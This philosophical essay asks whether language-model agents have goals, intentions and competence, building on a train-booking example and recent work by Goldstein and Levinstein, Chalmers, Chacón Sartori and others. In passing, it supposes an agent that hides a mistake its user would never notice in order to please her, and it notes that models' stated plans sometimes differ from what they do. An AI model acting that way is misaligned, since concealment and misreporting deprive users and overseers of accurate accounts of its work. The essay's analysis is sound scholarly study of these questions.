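Ruth is giving a recital in Edinburgh on Friday. She asks a language-model agent to book her a train from London that arrives by one o'clock and costs no more than £90. The agent can search timetables, read her calendar and buy tickets. It writes down the goal and finds a seat on the seven o'clock train for £70. Someone else buys that seat while the agent is filling in the form, so it searches again and buys a seat on the eight o'clock train for £84.

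A goal seems to have led to an action through some competence, but the four positions imply different descriptions of all three.

| Position | The agent's goal | Its competence | Its action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-desire model | A state that, with its information about trains, causes it to do what would get Ruth there | A background condition for success | Buying the ticket, under the descriptions that its goal explains |
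| Ryle | A tendency to keep working towards the booking when circumstances change | Reliable and adaptable booking | The booking as a whole, which needs no plan behind it to be intelligent |
| Background-capacity views | A state with definite content, if the agent can take requests in the right way | Capacities that no list of instructions could replace | Carrying out an intention, if training gave it those capacities |
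| Pavese | The outcome that its representation of the task specifies | A representation of the task in steps it can execute | Carrying out those steps under the guidance of that representation |

### One booking, four descriptions

On the belief-desire model, what the agent is made of doesn't matter, as long as its states cause its behaviour in the right way. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definition of desire, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The agent meets this condition if, for example, it would have looked for a coach had it read that the trains were on strike.

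Davidson would also want to know which reason the agent acted on. Suppose the eight o'clock train was within Ruth's budget and also came first in the search results. The agent writes that it chose the train for its price, but it might have chosen it because it was at the top. Researchers can test this by running the search again with the results in a different order, which is easier to do with an agent than with a person.

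Causal deviance is possible in artificial agents too. Suppose the agent is still comparing two trains and writes in its notes the command it would use to buy a seat on one of them. The surrounding software executes the note as a command and buys the seat. The agent's goal caused the purchase, and the purchase achieved the goal, but the agent didn't buy the ticket intentionally, just as Davidson's climber didn't intentionally let go of the rope. So the belief-desire model needs some account of control for artificial agents as well.

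A follower of Ryle would ask what the agent does when a web page changes its layout, or when the site moves the booking to Saturday without warning. An agent that can use only one website in one layout is like Nora, who can play her minuet at only one speed. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives similar advice about interpreting test results. A model may succeed by relying on superficial patterns, then fail after a trivial change to the task. It may also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure.

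In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a gigantic database. The machine is a difficulty for the Rylean view, because if competence is just reliable and adaptable performance, it seems to be competent at conversation. A follower of Ryle could answer that a skill covers indefinitely many situations, whereas any database covers only a finite number. Millière and Buckner point out that real language models aren't like this, since they produce new text and can memorise only a limited amount. But anyone who would still deny that Block's machine is intelligent, however large its database, must think that intelligence depends on how a performance is produced as well as how good it is.

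On the background-capacity views, the agent has to understand what Ruth left unsaid. She didn't rule out a night train with four changes, and she couldn't have listed everything she didn't want. The agent took her request the right way, so it at least behaves as if it had the capacities Searle described. That wouldn't have satisfied Searle, who argued in 1980 that a man who followed rules for arranging Chinese characters could give sensible answers without understanding Chinese, and that a computer running a program is in the same position. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, doubt that intuitions about this man carry over to language models. They estimate that a person would need about 500 million years of full-time work to do the arithmetic behind one short summary by GPT-3 by hand.

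Sellars's view depends more directly on training. His child learns to follow "I'll put my hand up now" by putting her hand up. Developers can similarly reward an agent for following "I'll search for trains" with a search. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori 2026) mentions an objection from Sambrotta, a philosopher in Sellars's tradition, that language models follow statistical patterns and not norms of inference. But the way a model learned doesn't settle what it learned. Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to infer from a model's initial training in predicting text that it can do nothing else. Training would be of the right kind, at least by Ryle's standard, if it gave the agent the ability to correct itself. Sellars's child also learns from people who hold her to what she says, and it is less clear that rewarding a model's outputs amounts to this.

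Pavese's view is the easiest to apply. The agent's plan is to search, compare, fill in the form and pay. If Ruth removes its access to payment, the plan still correctly describes how to book a train, but the agent can no longer execute every step. When she restores access, the agent becomes competent again without any practice. However, models sometimes write down a correct step and then take a different one, so a written plan of executable steps isn't enough for competence. The agent's competence has to consist in whatever representation guides its actions.

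### Whether such agents have beliefs and desires

To assess whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether the models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think there is good evidence of representation. In one experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. They could then use a probe to determine from the model's internal states whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Millière and Buckner add that when researchers altered the internal state for a square, the model predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board.

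This shows that the model uses information about the board, but not that it wants to win. Likewise, an agent could represent every train to Edinburgh without having the goal of putting Ruth on one. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers makes this distinction central to a research programme that uses AI systems' internal mechanisms to find out what they are doing. He argues that researchers need to identify a system's attitude to a proposition as well as the proposition itself. A system that represents that members of some group seldom get loans might believe this or aim to bring it about, and the two attitudes call for very different responses.

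Agents that write software provide better evidence of desires. They divide a job into parts, test their work and change their plans when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to describe this in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, but they see several complications, including that the agent's goals come from its user. This seems a weak objection, because a human assistant may also book a train only because Ruth asked her to, and what matters is whether she then acts on the goal.

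Many agents also begin each session without memory of earlier ones. But HM could intend to trace a star even though he never remembered having done it before. Although he had memories from before his surgery, his case suggests that an intention needn't leave a lasting memory.

Instability is a more serious problem. Goldstein and Levinstein note that a small change in wording can make a model behave very differently. Suppose the agent keeps to Ruth's budget when she writes "maximum £90" but ignores it when she writes "I can spend £90". Then the goal of getting her to Edinburgh within her budget doesn't explain its behaviour very well. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own goals, which helps if the agent's behaviour is stable within a conversation. They also suggest that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might lie behind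 the varied behaviour. That goal could explain almost anything after the fact, so it also needs to yield predictions, such as that the agent will hide a mistake Ruth would never notice. They conclude that whether models have robust dispositions to act is still an open question.

Their doubts have little to do with bodies. They point out that a person whose whole life took place in text could still have beliefs and desires. This is convincing for booking journeys, which people also do by typing. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world. On this view, a model needs a history of learning that favoured internal states because they kept track of the world, and training it to give accurate answers can provide one.

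Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue more directly, as Millière and Buckner describe. People say that chatbots answer questions, and they mean it literally. Answering takes beliefs and intentions, so people have good reason to attribute those to chatbots too. By the same reasoning, if the agent booked Ruth's train, it intended to. But people also say that a ticket machine sold them a ticket, and nobody concludes that the machine meant to. Cappelen and Dever need to explain the difference. The obvious explanation is that the agent can adapt to much more than the machine can, which makes the argument depend on competence.

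Chalmers avoids some of this dispute by introducing "generalized propositional attitudes", which don't require a mind. A thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. Ruth's agent easily has goals in this sense, but so does a new thermostat, and its goal turns on the heating without any training. If such goals count as goal representations, they are a counterexample to the claim that training is required, though a defender of the competence claim could reply that a thermostat does nothing intentionally.

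### Knowing facts and knowing what to do

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, a notion she takes from the philosopher Martin Davies. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it has an internal structure that corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour the rule describes, although nobody could simply read the rule off. This requires more than conforming to the rule. If a network correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs, its answers may fit both the rule that animals with pointed ears are cats and the rule that animals with slit pupils are cats, so conforming to a rule doesn't explain the answers. Tacit knowledge also differs from explicit storage, in which a traditional computer program stores a rule and looks it up.

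Davies denied that neural networks could meet his conditions for tacit knowledge. Budding thinks language models can meet them, and sees preliminary evidence that some do. She cites work in which Kevin Meng and colleagues changed a model's internal record of the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Berlin. The model then gave other answers that fitted the change, such as that someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate.

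The argument doesn't depend on whether a model has a body or anything at stake, and it concerns knowledge of facts more than skill. But it could help intellectualists, who need to show that knowledge can guide action without the agent first contemplating it. If someone asked an agent running the edited model to book a trip to the Eiffel Tower and it booked a train to Berlin, a stored "fact" would have guided its action, though the agent would still need to be able to book trains.

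Chacón Sartori argues that a language model can know how to do a task without knowing the facts that explain its success, and can also know the facts without knowing how to do the task. In one set of tests, a model tried to make programs run faster by choosing among 12 instructions for the compiler, the software that translates a program for the processor. It received only indirect signs of what the processor was doing. In the other set, it adjusted the training of a neural network by choosing among 24 settings, and received direct information about how the training was going. Each trial lasted ten rounds. Chacón Sartori counted an explanation as correct if the measurements changed as it had predicted.

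| Task | Actions that improved the result | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Adjusting a network's training | 60% | 90% |

In one compiler trial, Claude Opus 4.5 predicted that its changes would reduce how often the processor failed to find data in its fast memory. The program ran about 1 per cent faster, but the failure rate barely changed from 22.2 per cent. In a training trial, the model correctly worked out that its earlier change had made the training unstable, but its remedy didn't help, and the network's error rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

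These results are good evidence that a convincing explanation doesn't guarantee a good action, at least in these two tasks. They are weaker evidence for Ryle's distinction. Intellectualists say that someone who knows how to do something knows a way to do it, but needn't know why that way works. Susie is wrong about which of her habits annoys Joe, whereas the model chose an instruction that did speed up the program and was wrong only about how it did so. An intellectualist can therefore say that the model knew a way to speed up the program. In the training trial, the model knew what was wrong but may not have known what would fix it, and an intellectualist would say it lacked a fact.

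Chacón Sartori also argues that a system understands what it is doing only if it acts *because of* a correct explanation, and that language models lack this connection. The success rates don't establish that models' explanations fail to guide their actions. A man who misreads the forecast and takes an umbrella is acting on a false belief, even if the umbrella turns out to be useful as a sunshade. In the same way, the model may have chosen its compiler instruction because of its mistaken theory. Editing the model's explanation, as researchers could do with Gemma 2's rationale, would help settle whether it did.

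### Life, history and a stake in the outcome

Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are agents. They reject the view that having a mind is a matter of drawing inferences from representations, under which models could easily count as agents. On their account, an agent produces and maintains itself, has norms that arise from what it needs to keep going, and is the source of its own interactions with its surroundings. Their example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. It makes its own membrane, and sugar is good for it because without food it would fall apart.

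Ruth's agent doesn't maintain itself, and nothing happens to it if she misses her recital. Barandiaran and Almendros would call booking a train a "task", which a machine performs as an operation and a person performs as an action. But they accept that an agent comes closer to being the source of what it does when it writes its own plans and uses tools.

This argument requires an agent to have a stake in staying alive. An agent without one would fail the test even if it never made a mistake. An ordinary robot would fail too, because it has a body but doesn't have to keep it alive. The bacterium passes without any training, so the argument doesn't support the competence claim either.

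The argument applies less clearly to ordinary human goals. A travel agent doesn't book Ruth's train to stay alive. Barandiaran and Almendros answer that people also maintain a network of habits and an identity, from which further norms arise. One of them, for example, takes care over a sentence because he identifies himself as a philosopher. But if habits can give someone a stake, an artificial agent whose past choices shaped its later ones might develop a similar stake. Barandiaran and Almendros would have to explain why those habits didn't count.

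Mariel Goddu, Alva Noë and Evan Thompson objected in 2024 to crediting language models with knowledge. They argued that this treats the systems as agents when they are only models, and that being able to predict doesn't imply causal understanding. The argument about prediction concerns skill, and applies less clearly to an agent that can try something and see what happens. The argument about agency fits a timetable well, because Ruth is the one who uses it to find a train. It fits the booking agent less well, because that agent responded to the lost seat while Ruth was doing something else. A critic can still say that this response isn't enough for agency, but would need a further argument, such as that an agent must have a stake in what happens.

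van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set a test that requires neither life nor consciousness. An agent is a system that some things are *up to*. It may be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent always depends on its surroundings, on its "adaptive repertoire", which is the range of ways in which it can interact with them, and on its "accessible history", which is what it has learned and achieved as an individual. Its actions and goals change these in turn.

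On this account, the bacterium probably isn't an agent. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that a single-celled organism's reactions seem to depend on what kind of organism it is rather than on what it has learned. Ruth's agent would do better if it remembered that she had once missed a ten-minute connection, and so allowed her twenty minutes. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded in 2024 that language models were not yet agents, but thought that a model with a suitable memory and tools might become one.

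Their test comes closest of these to the competence claim, because it requires individual learning as well as a range of abilities. It is unclear whether a model's original training counts as part of its history. Every copy of the model shares that training, so it doesn't distinguish one agent from another, but it does explain most of what each can do. The requirement also seems too strong for first actions. Shepherd's imagined animal defends its burrow from the first intruder it meets, and it would be odd to say that this defence wasn't up to the animal because it had never defended the burrow before.

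### Attributing a goal to a system that can state it

When the agent writes that its goal is to get Ruth to Edinburgh by one o'clock, it is mostly repeating her request, so the statement is weak evidence of what it will do. The agent would give better evidence by looking for another train when one sells out and keeping to her budget however she words it. If an agent could only buy the first ticket on a list, we could not tell whether it was aiming at Edinburgh or just at buying a ticket. Competence therefore matters for attributing goals as well as achieving them, because an agent's behaviour can show which outcome it is aiming at only if it can reach that outcome in different ways.

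Looking inside the model may eventually help, but current methods aren't reliable enough. Chalmers hopes for "thought logging" systems that keep a running record of an AI system's attitudes. Millière and Buckner describe a study by Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann in which probes that had learned to pick out true statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements.

None of this shows that an agent would be worse off if its goal went unmet. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the view that a being can be harmed if it has desires that can go unsatisfied, but they add that the being may also have to be conscious. Something can have a goal in Chalmers's generalised sense without having a mind, so finding such a goal in an agent wouldn't settle whether it had the kind of desires that view requires.

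Researchers could also test whether the agent's written goal guides its action by changing "Edinburgh" to "Glasgow" in its notes and leaving Ruth's request as it was. If the agent then booked a train to Glasgow, its notes would be guiding its action, much as Otto's notebook guides his. If it still booked Edinburgh without mentioning the difference, something else would be guiding it, and the sentence in its notes would be at most a report of its goal.
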